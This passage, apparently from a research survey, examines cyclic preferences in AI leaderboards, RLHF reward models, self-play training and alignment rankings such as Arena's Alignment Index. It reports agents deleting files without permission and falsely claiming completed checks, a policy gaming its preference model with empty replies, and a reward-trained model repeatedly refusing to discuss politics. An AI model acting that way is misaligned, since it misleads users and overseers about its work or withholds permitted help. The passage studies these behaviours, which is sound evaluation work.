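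Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium can jump in this way, as maximal lotteries can. Researchers could replay a game until it was clear which agent wins more than half the time, but on a leaderboard it takes about 9,600 votes on a single pair to distinguish a 51% win rate from an even split.

The rules of Go determine who won a game, but a preference vote between two AI policies depends on who is asked and what they wanted. Collecting more votes would therefore show which policy people prefer only for one particular mix of users and prompts.

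An equilibrium is also a better guide when there is a real opponent. A StarCraft player faces rivals who prepare counter-strategies, so a good rating should account for the hardest opponent. But when someone picks a chatbot to help with emails, no opponent will respond by picking the model that beats it. For that person, an average over typical prompts may be more useful than a rating against the hardest opponent.

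Researchers disagree about whether repeated prompts should count. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* argues that they should not, since anyone can flood an open site with prompts that favour one model. Lanctot and colleagues object that if a method ignores copies of a task, the evaluator cannot mark some tasks as more important. A thousand people asking for help with the same kind of spreadsheet are evidence of what users need, but a thousand identical prompts from one developer are an attack. The ratings treat these cases the same because the table of results doesn't record who sent each prompt. A site that records this could limit how often it counts each account while still counting repeated prompts from different users.

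## What cyclic preferences do to reward models and trained policies

When developers train a chatbot with RLHF, a cycle in human preferences among the responses to a prompt can change what the chatbot says, because training pushes the policy towards whichever response the reward model scores highest. Newer methods learn pairwise preferences directly and can represent cycles. They work as intended when researchers build a cycle into the data, but there is little evidence that improvements in ordinary chatbots come from handling cycles.

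### Which preferences a reward can represent

A reward model can agree with every majority only if the majorities form no cycle. Around a cycle, each response would need a higher reward than the next, so the first would need a higher reward than itself. If there are no cycles and no ties, a reward equal to the number of other responses that a response beats will agree with every majority. If A beats B, then A also beats everything that B beats, because otherwise there would be a cycle. Counting B itself, A has more wins than B and so gets a higher reward.

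Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence without assuming a specific formula for turning rewards into win rates, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula or training a larger reward model cannot resolve a cycle.

### How training settles on one response

RLHF maximises the policy's average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant, τ, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

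(its probability under the starting model) × exp(its reward / τ).

When τ is small, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. In the running example, the least-squares scores are −0.147 for A, −0.068 for B and 0.216 for C. If the starting model is equally likely to produce each response, training on these scores gives the following policies.

| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
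| 1 | 28% | 31% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 5% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With a small τ, the policy almost always produces C, although 55% of people prefer B to C. Small values of τ are realistic. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 and got the best results with 0.001.

As shown earlier, any response in a cycle can rank first, depending on which pair is missing from the data. Pásztor and colleagues point out that training then settles on that response. In Condorcet's example, a policy trained without comparisons of A with C would settle on A, although two thirds of people prefer C to A. In practice, the starting model usually generates the responses that annotators compare, so the responses it tends to generate influence which pairs are common.

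Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, adjusts the policy's probabilities directly instead of training a separate reward model, but it still uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict people's choices. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that cyclic preferences cause the same kind of error in DPO as in a reward model.

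### When reward learning still finds the majority's choice

Like leaderboard scores, reward learning can miss a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares reward learning to Borda's rule, which has the same fault. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven of its ten comparisons, blue six and green two. Red therefore gets the highest reward, even though three of the five people like blue best.

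Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer an explanation for why RLHF works so well even though it can make such mistakes. They point out that developers usually pay for only one label per pair of responses. If every pair has exactly one label, the fitted rewards rank the responses by how many comparisons they won. A response that won all its comparisons, the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels, therefore gets the highest reward. If the labels form a cycle of three, all three responses get the same reward.

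However, the winner of the recorded labels may not be the population's choice. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response to each of three others. If a different, randomly chosen person labels each pair, that response wins all three comparisons only 0.6³ = 22% of the time. In an OpenAI procedure that Xiao and colleagues quote, a single labeller instead ranks four to nine responses to a prompt. Those labels cannot form a cycle, but they record only that person's ranking.

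Xiao and colleagues also propose a remedy for developers who collect several labels per pair. Developers include each pair in the training data once, with the majority's choice as the winner. Reward learning then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of rivals they beat. In the colour example, blue beats two rivals, red beats one and green beats none, so blue gets the highest reward. In the running example, each response beats one rival, so all three get the same reward and the policy keeps the starting model's probabilities. The remedy avoids an arbitrary choice but ignores the size of the majorities.

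These results assume that each response's reward can be set independently. A real reward model calculates rewards from features of the text, so a label on one response also affects the rewards of similar responses. Dong and colleagues study the effect of making those features more detailed, using a three-response cycle with two-thirds majorities. If the features don't distinguish two of the responses, the model must predict an even split between them. Even when they distinguish all three, no rewards fit, because the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.1 and reward differences must add up to zero.

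Dong and colleagues divide the prediction error into two parts, one from distinctions that the features miss and one from preferences that no reward can fit. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second. In experiments with simulated data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Where the total error rose in the experiments, imperfect fitting is a more likely cause than cycles making detailed features harmful. If the detailed features include all the information in the simpler ones, a reward model can ignore the additions, so the best possible fit cannot get worse. In the three-response example, the best fit gives all the responses equal rewards with either set of features, and the total error is the same.

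### Training a policy against itself

Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, avoids rewards altogether. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Collect comparisons, as in RLHF.
2. Train a preference model that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first.
3. Have the current policy write several responses to a prompt, and use the preference model to estimate how often each one beats the others.
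4. Make the responses with high win rates more likely and those with low win rates less likely, then repeat from step 3 with the new policy.

The goal is a Nash policy, which no other policy beats on average under the preference model. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), a later method, carries out step 4 by multiplying each response's probability by

exp(η × its win rate against the current policy)

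and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant η controls the size of each step.

In the running example, a policy that starts with equal probabilities first shifts toward C, which wins 55% against that mixture, compared with 48% for B and 47% for A. Once C is common enough, B does best because it beats C. As B becomes common, A starts to gain, and then C again. The policy may keep circling, but with suitable step sizes its average over all rounds approaches the Nash policy, which is the maximal lottery from an earlier section (1/7 A, 4/7 B and 2/7 C).

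Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the two always coincide if there is no KL penalty and people who are indifferent choose at random. With a penalty, the policy stays closer to the starting model and may lose to some other policies. The convergence guarantee also applies to the average of all the policies, but developers normally keep the last one. Researchers have since developed self-play methods whose last policy converges too.

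Liu and colleagues show that if there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, a Nash policy mixes at least three responses. It cannot mix only two, because the one that beats the other would also beat the mixture.

### Preference models that can represent cycles

A preference model that takes two responses together as input can represent any cycle, but it is slow. Comparing every pair among 20 responses takes 190 evaluations, while a reward model needs only 20. The General Preference Model (GPM) also needs only 20 because it processes each response separately and gives it a list of numbers instead of a single reward. With two numbers per response, GPM's score for one response against another is a constant times the log-odds from the disc model that Bertrand and colleagues applied to games. Longer lists add more terms of the same kind.

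With only two numbers per response, GPM cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members. Each response is a point in a plane, and it beats the points that lie less than half a turn from it in one direction. The points of a cycle surround the origin, so no single point can have them all within that half turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that using more numbers per response helps, but that for any fixed number, some cycle still cannot be represented together with a response that beats all its members.

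Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary reward r to GPM's score:

log-odds that i beats j = r(i) − r(j) + GPM score of i against j.

The GPM score cannot exceed a fixed size, so a response with a high enough reward can beat every member of a cycle. In theory, the reward captures the consistent ranking and the GPM score captures the cycles. This separation is exact only if the GPM numbers average to zero across responses. In one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51, so the GPM score also contained some of the ranking. The size of the GPM score is therefore a poor measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

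### Letting a second response answer the first

Pásztor and colleagues propose a different game, Stackelberg learning, in which the players take turns. A Leader writes a response, and a Follower reads it and tries to write one that people prefer. The Leader is trained to write responses that people will prefer to the Follower's as often as possible. One language model can play both roles, since the Follower's prompt is a request to improve the previous answer.

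Without a KL penalty, the Leader picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest, which is the minimax rule from an earlier section. In the running example, it always picks C, and the Follower answers with B. The Leader is predictable, unlike a Nash policy, but like minimax, it can pick a response that narrowly loses to every other.

The Follower is useful when a person can ask for another answer. In Condorcet's example with equal groups, two independent samples from the Nash policy include a given user's favourite 56% of the time, and three include it 70% of the time. If the Leader instead picks the first response at random and the Follower keeps responding to the latest one, these figures rise to 67% and 100%, because the Follower moves around the cycle without repeating a response. The Follower has no information about the user's preferences, so this advantage depends on the favourite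 being part of the cycle.

### Tests with built-in cycles

Maura-Rivero and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name its favourite colour out of red, green and blue. For each experiment they invented a population and drew 2,048 comparisons from it. They trained one copy of Gemma with a reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and another with a self-play method called SPO.

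| Invented population | Reward model and PPO | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer blue to red, with no green option | Blue | Blue |
| 60% rank blue, red, green and 40% rank red, green, blue | Red | Blue |
| Equal groups with Condorcet's three rankings | Green | About a third each |

In the last population, the training goal clearly made the difference. The three colours should have had equal rewards, but with about 680 comparisons per pair, sampling noise put one slightly ahead, and PPO settled on it. The second population had no cycle, and self-play did better there because it picked the Condorcet winner and reward learning did not. Both results match the theory, although a single prompt with three one-word answers is weak evidence of how the methods handle long responses.

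Huang and colleagues constructed cyclic preferences over realistic text. They took prompts with four responses from UltraFeedback and used its ratings on several criteria to construct preferences in which three responses formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. Preference models learned to recognise the best response before they learned the cycle. The first step raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%, which is the expected score for a model that gets the three comparisons with the best response right and guesses the other three.

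The combined model learned to recognise the best response faster than a GPM with four numbers per response, and its final accuracy was higher. A GPM with two numbers per response did not learn the cycle. An ordinary reward model could get at most five of the six comparisons right for each prompt. The experiment shows that the combined model can represent this pattern, but not that the pattern is common in people's preferences.

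### Tests with simulated preferences

Pásztor and colleagues simulated preferences using HelpSteer2, in which people rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a separate reward model for each attribute and counted lower complexity and verbosity as better. The simulated preference for one response over another was the share of the five models that scored it higher. These preferences contained a cycle for 57% of prompts, but each prompt had 20 responses, which gave 1,140 triples that could each form a cycle.

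They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small model, with three methods. The scores below are average simulated preferences, so 50% means an even result.

| Trained policy | Against the starting model | Against the reward-trained policy | Against the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained | 59% | – | 39% |
| Nash | 72% | 61% | – |
| Stackelberg Leader | 73% | 61% | 50% |
| Stackelberg Follower | 80% | 66% | 59% |

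The Nash policy's lead over the reward-trained policy may not come from handling cycles, because the two were trained for different objectives. The reward-trained policy maximised the average of the five rewards, so large gains on some attributes could offset losses on others. It beat the starting model 89% of the time on complexity and 85% on verbosity, but only 32% on helpfulness. When the researchers sampled it repeatedly, it kept giving the same refusal to discuss politics. A fairer baseline would be a single reward fitted to the same simulated preferences that the other methods used.

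The Follower's advantage is also hard to attribute to cycles, because the Follower gets a second attempt at each answer and the researchers trained it to use that attempt well. When the Nash policy tried to improve its own answers without such training, its second attempts scored 49% against its first, compared with 61% for the Follower. Learning to revise clearly helped, but developers can also use an ordinary reward to teach a model to revise.

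In a larger test, Pásztor and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 using another AI model's verdicts. On AlpacaEval, corrected for length, the starting model scored 8.8%, the Leader 35.0%, the Follower 44.6% and a version trained with DPO 33.4%. The Leader's small advantage over DPO could come from its training data, because it learned from judgements of its own new responses, while the DPO version learned from a fixed set of responses and verdicts from other models. The Follower was less accurate than the starting model at following precise instructions (61.9% compared with 67.5%).

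Huang and colleagues' comparison is better because they used self-play with both an ordinary reward model and their combined model. Their method, DSPPO, is a version of SPPO that changes the weights of the reward and cyclic parts from round to round. They used it to train Gemma 2 9B, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.4% |
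| Self-play with an ordinary reward model | 48.8% |
| DSPPO with the combined model | 52.2% |

About three quarters of the total gain came from self-play with a reward model that cannot represent a cycle. The remaining 3.4 points could come from better handling of cycles, a more accurate preference model, or the changing weights.

DSPPO's changing weights are evidence against a large role for cycles. In round t, the method gives the cyclic part a weight of 1 − 1/√t and the reward part 1 + 1/√t. Over three rounds, the cyclic part's weight rose from 0 to 0.29 to 0.42, while the reward part's fell from 2 to 1.58. In a smaller comparison on AlpacaEval, this schedule scored 44.8%, while keeping both weights at 1, which gives cycles more weight, scored 43.0%.

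With Llama 3.1 8B as the base, the combined model also scored slightly higher on RewardBench 2 than an ordinary reward model (70.95% versus 70.10%). But most prompts in that benchmark have one response that is better by design, so a model can do well without representing cycles. Huang and colleagues emphasise the part where several answers are equally correct, but there the combined model got 76 of 102 items right (74.51%) and the ordinary model got 75 (73.53%). Removing one of the combined model's constraints changed its overall score by more than half a point in some versions, so the 0.85-point lead may not reflect its ability to represent cycles.

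### The missing test with human votes

The main results of these training experiments come from invented populations, simulated preferences or AI judges. Huang and colleagues checked how well GPT models' judgments agree with people's, but agreement on typical responses does not show that their preferences form the same cycles. As an earlier section explained, AI judges' preferences can form cycles where people's do not, and AI judges can miss disagreements between groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that some of the work connecting training methods to voting rules is not yet settled practice.

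To separate the effect of cycles from other improvements, researchers could collect several human votes on every pair among a few responses to each prompt. They would then train two policies by self-play from the same starting model, with the same number of new responses. The first would use a single reward fitted to the votes, and the second a preference model that can represent cycles. New annotators would compare the two policies' responses, and researchers would total the results separately for prompts where a reliable cycle leaves no Condorcet winner and prompts where there is one. If the second policy's advantage were just as large on prompts with a Condorcet winner, it would have to come from something other than cycles, such as a more accurate model or avoiding Borda's mistakes.

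The benefit across all prompts may be small. The preferences of the designer panels formed cycles for only 11.7% of prompts, and a policy that always produces the same member of a cycle will lose only narrowly if the majorities are close.

### What a Nash policy does not guarantee

A Nash policy is unbeaten only according to the preference model, so it can exploit that model's mistakes. Pásztor and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation with one version of their Stackelberg method, which scored 85% against the starting model by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. The simulated preferences rewarded these replies for being brief and simple. Nash learning could produce the same problem, because it also maximises performance under the preference model. Representing cycles doesn't correct for annotators who reward flattery or overlook errors.

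A Nash policy can also exclude a compromise that nobody ranks last. Suppose that three equal groups rank responses A, B and C as in Condorcet's example, and that in each group 49% rank a fourth response, D, second and 51% rank it third. D then loses to each of the others by 49.7% to 50.3%. The Nash policy never produces D. It produces A, B and C a third of the time each, so everyone gets their last choice a third of the time. Always producing D would avoid this. If people mind a bad answer more than they value a perfect one, they may be better off with D, but pairwise votes do not measure the strength of their preferences.

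When there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy produces only that response, however large the minority that prefers another. Xiao and colleagues argue that if 60% of people prefer one response and 40% another, a fairer policy would produce them in those proportions. RLHF can do this if τ is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to produce either. Nash learning preserves variety only when there is no Condorcet winner, and there is limited evidence about how often that happens for AI responses.

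Variety matters more when users can choose among several samples. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, measure how often a user likes at least one of k samples as much as any single rival response. A Nash policy guarantees 50% with one sample, but extra samples need not help. If 51% of people prefer A to B, 49% prefer B to A, and everyone ranks all other responses lower, the Nash policy always produces A, so 49% of people would still prefer B even after a hundred samples.

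Cai and Zheng instead propose a game with k + 1 players, in which each player writes one response and wins if a user prefers it to all the others. If every player uses the same policy, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time on average. In equilibrium, no rival response can win more often than that against k samples from the policy, so a user will prefer at least one of the samples to the rival at least k/(k + 1) of the time. This is 67% for two samples and 90% for nine, and Cai and Zheng prove that no method can guarantee more in general.

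In the 51-to-49 example with two samples, the equilibrium policy produces A 50.5% of the time and B 49.5%. B beats the pair only when the user prefers B and both samples are A, which happens 0.49 × 0.505² = 12.5% of the time, and A does no better. The pair therefore matches or beats any single rival at least 87.5% of the time, compared with 51% for the Nash policy. About 75% of users get their favourite, because some who prefer A see only B and some who prefer B see only A. If users choose at random between identical responses, a single sample from this policy would lose to A slightly more than half the time, so a developer has to decide in advance how many answers users will see. Finding the equilibrium is also harder with more than two players, because self-play is not generally guaranteed to reach it.

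## When comparisons can support the claim that one model is better aligned

Developers often want to claim that a new model is better aligned than an old one or a competitor's, meaning roughly that it behaves more as people intend. Whether comparisons support this claim depends on what the developer means by it and whether the people comparing the models could see the relevant flaws.

### Four meanings of "better aligned"

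"A is better aligned than B" can mean that people prefer A in a direct comparison, that A has a higher score, that A beats every rival, or that A does better on each of several criteria. Suppose people comparing three models prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 80% of the time and C to A 52% of the time. In separate tests, A is more honest than B but less helpful.

| Meaning | Result | Better-aligned model |
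|---|---|---|
| Wins the direct comparison | A beats B 55% of the time | A |
| Has the higher score | A's average win rate is 51.5% and B's is 62.5% | B |
| Beats every rival | A loses to C, and B loses to A | Neither |
| Does better on each criterion | A is more honest, and B is more helpful | Neither |

The developers of A and B could each truthfully advertise their own model as the better-aligned one.

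In this example, A beats B and B beats C, but A loses to C. As in the running example, Bradley-Terry scores fitted without the comparison of A with C would predict the wrong winner. The triangle inequality from the first section gives a safer estimate. If every vote comes from some consistent ranking, and the same mix of people and prompts is used for each pair, A's win rate against C is at least

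(A's win rate against B) + (B's win rate against C) − 100%.

Here that is only 35%. A majority for A over C is guaranteed only if A's win rate over B and B's win rate over C add up to more than 150%.

Developers take a similar risk if they compare each version of a model only with the previous one. Suppose version 2 beats version 1 55% of the time, and version 3 beats version 2 55% of the time. Version 3 could still win only 10% of its comparisons with version 1. This happens if 45% of people rank the versions 2, 1, 3 from best to worst, 45% rank them 1, 3, 2, and 10% rank them 3, 2, 1. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but only a direct comparison with version 1 can rule it out.

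### Cycles between criteria

Comparing models on several criteria can produce a cycle even when everyone agrees about how the models behave, as in the earlier example with accuracy, brevity and tone. A cycle also arises if all evaluators rank three models ABC for honesty, BCA for harmlessness and CAB for helpfulness. More annotators would not remove this cycle, because it does not come from disagreement or noise.

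Giving the criteria different weights does not remove the cycle either, unless one criterion gets at least half the total weight. For example, B does better than A only on harmlessness, so A stays ahead of B as long as harmlessness has less than half the weight. If harmlessness has more than half, its ranking decides every pair. To break the cycle in any other way, evaluators have to consider how large the differences are.

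Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found cycles like this in the published results of 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. They treated each metric as a voter. On formal logic, three metrics ranked three of the models as follows.

| Metric | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
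| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

That figure is weak evidence about alignment, since the metrics measured only accuracy and efficiency. Trivial differences also decide some of the comparisons. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, although it is 25 percentage points less accurate. A subject counts toward the figure if any three models form a cycle. The 22 models with results for every subject form 1,540 sets of three, so even if only one set in 500 were cyclic, a typical subject would have about three cycles.

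Gordienko and colleagues tested more systematically how common the cycles are, using 83 smaller sets of models, most with three to five members, and 42 combinations of three to six metrics. Comparing models by a majority of the metrics gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. With three metrics, the result depended on how many of them measured the same thing.

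| Metrics | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.9% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.8% |

Cycles should therefore be rare if measures of alignment tend to agree, and *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) suggests that they do. It tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction) and scheming. Models that scored high in one category tended to score high in the others. However, this correlation can arise simply because weak models do badly at everything. Even the best models had gaps in specific categories, so trade-offs between criteria could still produce cycles among them.

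### Conditions for a consistent ranking

Gordienko and colleagues give three conditions, any one of which prevents a cycle. The first two also require an odd number of metrics, to avoid ties.

- **Single-peakedness:** the models fit on a line, and each metric ranks them lower the further they are from its favourite on either side.
- **Group separability:** any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though metrics may disagree about which group is better.
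- **Near-agreement:** no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

An earlier section showed why single-peaked preferences cannot form a cycle. Under group separability, any three models include one, X, that every metric ranks either first or last of the three. X beats both others if most metrics rank it first and loses to both if most rank it last, but a cycle would require X to beat one and lose to the other. Near-agreement prevents cycles because a cycle requires rankings such as ABC and BCA, which disagree about two pairs.

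A benchmark can fail all three conditions and still give a consistent ranking. On OpenML, a repository of machine-learning datasets, only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others, but the remaining models had no consistent ranking.

If no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the top cycle as a shortlist, along with the conflicting results inside it. The shortlist was shorter than the full list of models on 18 of the remaining 19 datasets. The evaluator can then choose from it based on what matters most for the application.

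Averaging each model's rank over the metrics always avoids cycles, but the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. On high-school world history, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models moved GPT-3.5 from below Claude 3 Opus to above it. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

### Arena's Alignment Index

In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index that measures how AI agents behave while people use them for real tasks. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the index focuses on three behaviours: taking actions the user did not request, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have completed a task, which Arena calls deceptive completion. Arena found that alignment was improving from one generation of models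 to the next, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

Models cannot form a cycle when they are ranked by a single measured rate. If A takes unauthorised actions less often than B, and B less often than C, then A takes them less often than C. The comparison is fair only if the models face similar users and tasks. Arena addressed this in its first agent leaderboard, in June 2026, by randomly assigning models to sessions.

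Rates still have sampling error. If the 90,000 sessions were divided evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A measured rate of 3% would then have a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 3.6%, so models with similar rates could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

A ranking based on several rates also depends on how much each behaviour counts. Suppose that three models fail at these rates:

| Model | Unauthorised actions | False attribution | Deceptive completion | Average |
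|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 13% | 4% | 6.3% |
| B | 6% | 2% | 8% | 5.3% |
| C | 8% | 8% | 2% | 6.0% |

A does better than B on two of the three behaviours, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two. Averaging the rates breaks the cycle and puts B first. But counting unauthorised actions twice puts A first, and counting deceptive completion twice puts C first. Any choice of weights, including equal weights, is a judgement about how many wrongly attributed quotations are as bad as one deleted file.

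Evaluators often average results across measures. Arena's June leaderboard calculated a separate result for each signal, such as whether users approved of the work, and then averaged them. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, ranks models for risk by their average over six tests, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Other evaluators use different criteria. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents another "Alignment Index", whose four dimensions are partly based on the EU's AI Act.

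A combined index can also rank models differently from the measure a particular user cares about. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall ranking by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher than it on task completion, 1,346 to 1,338.

The rates depend on how misbehaviour is defined. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to check transcripts for misbehaviour. It counted a session as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse. A stricter definition would give lower rates and could change the models' ranking if some make many small mistakes and others make a few serious ones.

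The choice of judge could also affect the order. In a separate study, Arena found that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. A similar bias in labelling misbehaviour would favour models from the judge's developer.

### Flaws that voters cannot see

Some researchers count preference votes as evidence of alignment. *EigenBench*, by Chang, Piff and colleagues, lists Chatbot Arena among existing alignment benchmarks. Votes can be good evidence when a flaw is easy to see, such as an insult or an ignored instruction, but they are poor evidence when the user cannot tell that anything is wrong.

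Factual errors are a clear example. Arena extracted more than two million claims from models' answers and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each was true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual on average, and Arena calls the two measures "largely orthogonal". A long answer full of claims can seem thorough and win a vote even if some of them are wrong. But a model that declines to answer makes no false claims and is of little use.

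Arena now offers a ranking that combines the two measures, with a default weight of 25% for factuality. Most of the models that people like best lose points as that weight increases. Anthropic's models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual, so the weight can affect which developer ranks higher.

Users can also miss deceptive completion. An agent that leaves part of a job undone sometimes presents the result as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". A user who does not check the work may approve it, and the approval counts in the agent's favour. In Xing's theory of unequal attention, differences like this have a multiplier close to zero, so collecting more votes would not reveal them.

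Arena's preference and alignment rankings for October 2026 differed. 杨 (2026), in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the mid-month preference ranking with 1525 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1507 and two other Claude models with 1504 each. On the first Alignment Index, OpenAI's models were at the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. Hidden flaws are only one possible reason for the difference, since the index measures how models behave as agents, while the preference ranking uses votes on their answers.

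Developers can also optimise a model for votes. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on Arena. The site's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had customised this version for human preference and should have made that clearer. They then added the publicly released version separately. Llama 4 Maverick was the Condorcet winner in one of the Arena datasets discussed earlier, but that result supports a claim about the public model only if people voted on the public version.

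### Private variants and unequal sampling

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena comparisons of 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many results favours lucky ones. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. For scores with a 95% interval of ±10 points, that is about 10 points, or five times the gap between Arena's top two models in early September 2026. Fresh votes on the chosen variant would remove this luck, but the company would still have picked the variant voters like best, which may not be the most honest or careful.

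Some companies' models also appeared far more often than others'. Models from OpenAI or Google made up as much as 34% of a day's sample, about ten times the highest share for developers such as the Allen Institute for AI. Uneven sampling can change the ranking when the votes have a cyclic component, as shown earlier. So can removing models, and Singh and colleagues found that Arena had silently retired 205 of the 243 models.

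More data can also help a company adapt its models to Arena's users. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such a gain may not carry over to other users, let alone to behaviour that voters cannot observe.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena disputed some of their figures. It objected to a claim that open-source models account for 8.8% of the data, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because of how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues estimate 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with downloadable weights but more restrictive terms, or 38.6% in total. Arena also challenged the claim that private testing can raise a score by more than 100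 points.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each company can test at once. They also ask Arena to sample models more fairly, treat open and proprietary models equally when retiring them, and list every model it retires. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test unreleased models under anonymous labels. But once Arena begins testing a public model, it will not stop the test and will publish the score.

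### What to report

Readers could check a claim about alignment if the evaluator published:

- the win rate, number of votes and margin of error for every pair of models, so that nobody has to infer one result from others
- a test of whether single scores fit the win rates, and a list of any majority cycles that persist when the evaluator resamples the votes
- whether any model beats all the others, and by how much
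- separate results for each criterion and each group of users, since a pooled result can hide reversals like those between languages on Arena
- the rule and weights behind the final ranking, including any protection for small groups, such as a robust lottery
- the exact version of each model, the number of variants tested privately, and how the evaluator chose the pairings.

To show that a model named in advance beats every rival, the evaluator can test it against each rival separately at the 5% level. If the claim is false, the model does not beat some rival, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test against that rival. The tests need to be stricter if the evaluator picks the model after seeing the results, or searches hundreds of triples for a cycle, because some results will then pass by chance.

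Naming a winner is usually safer than publishing a full ranking. When Gordienko and colleagues resampled the MMLU questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 76%.

In the running example, an evaluator could report the three win rates, state that no model beat both of the others, and add that C wins under minimax. To call C the best-aligned model, the evaluator would also need a reason for using minimax and evidence that users could see the flaws that matter.
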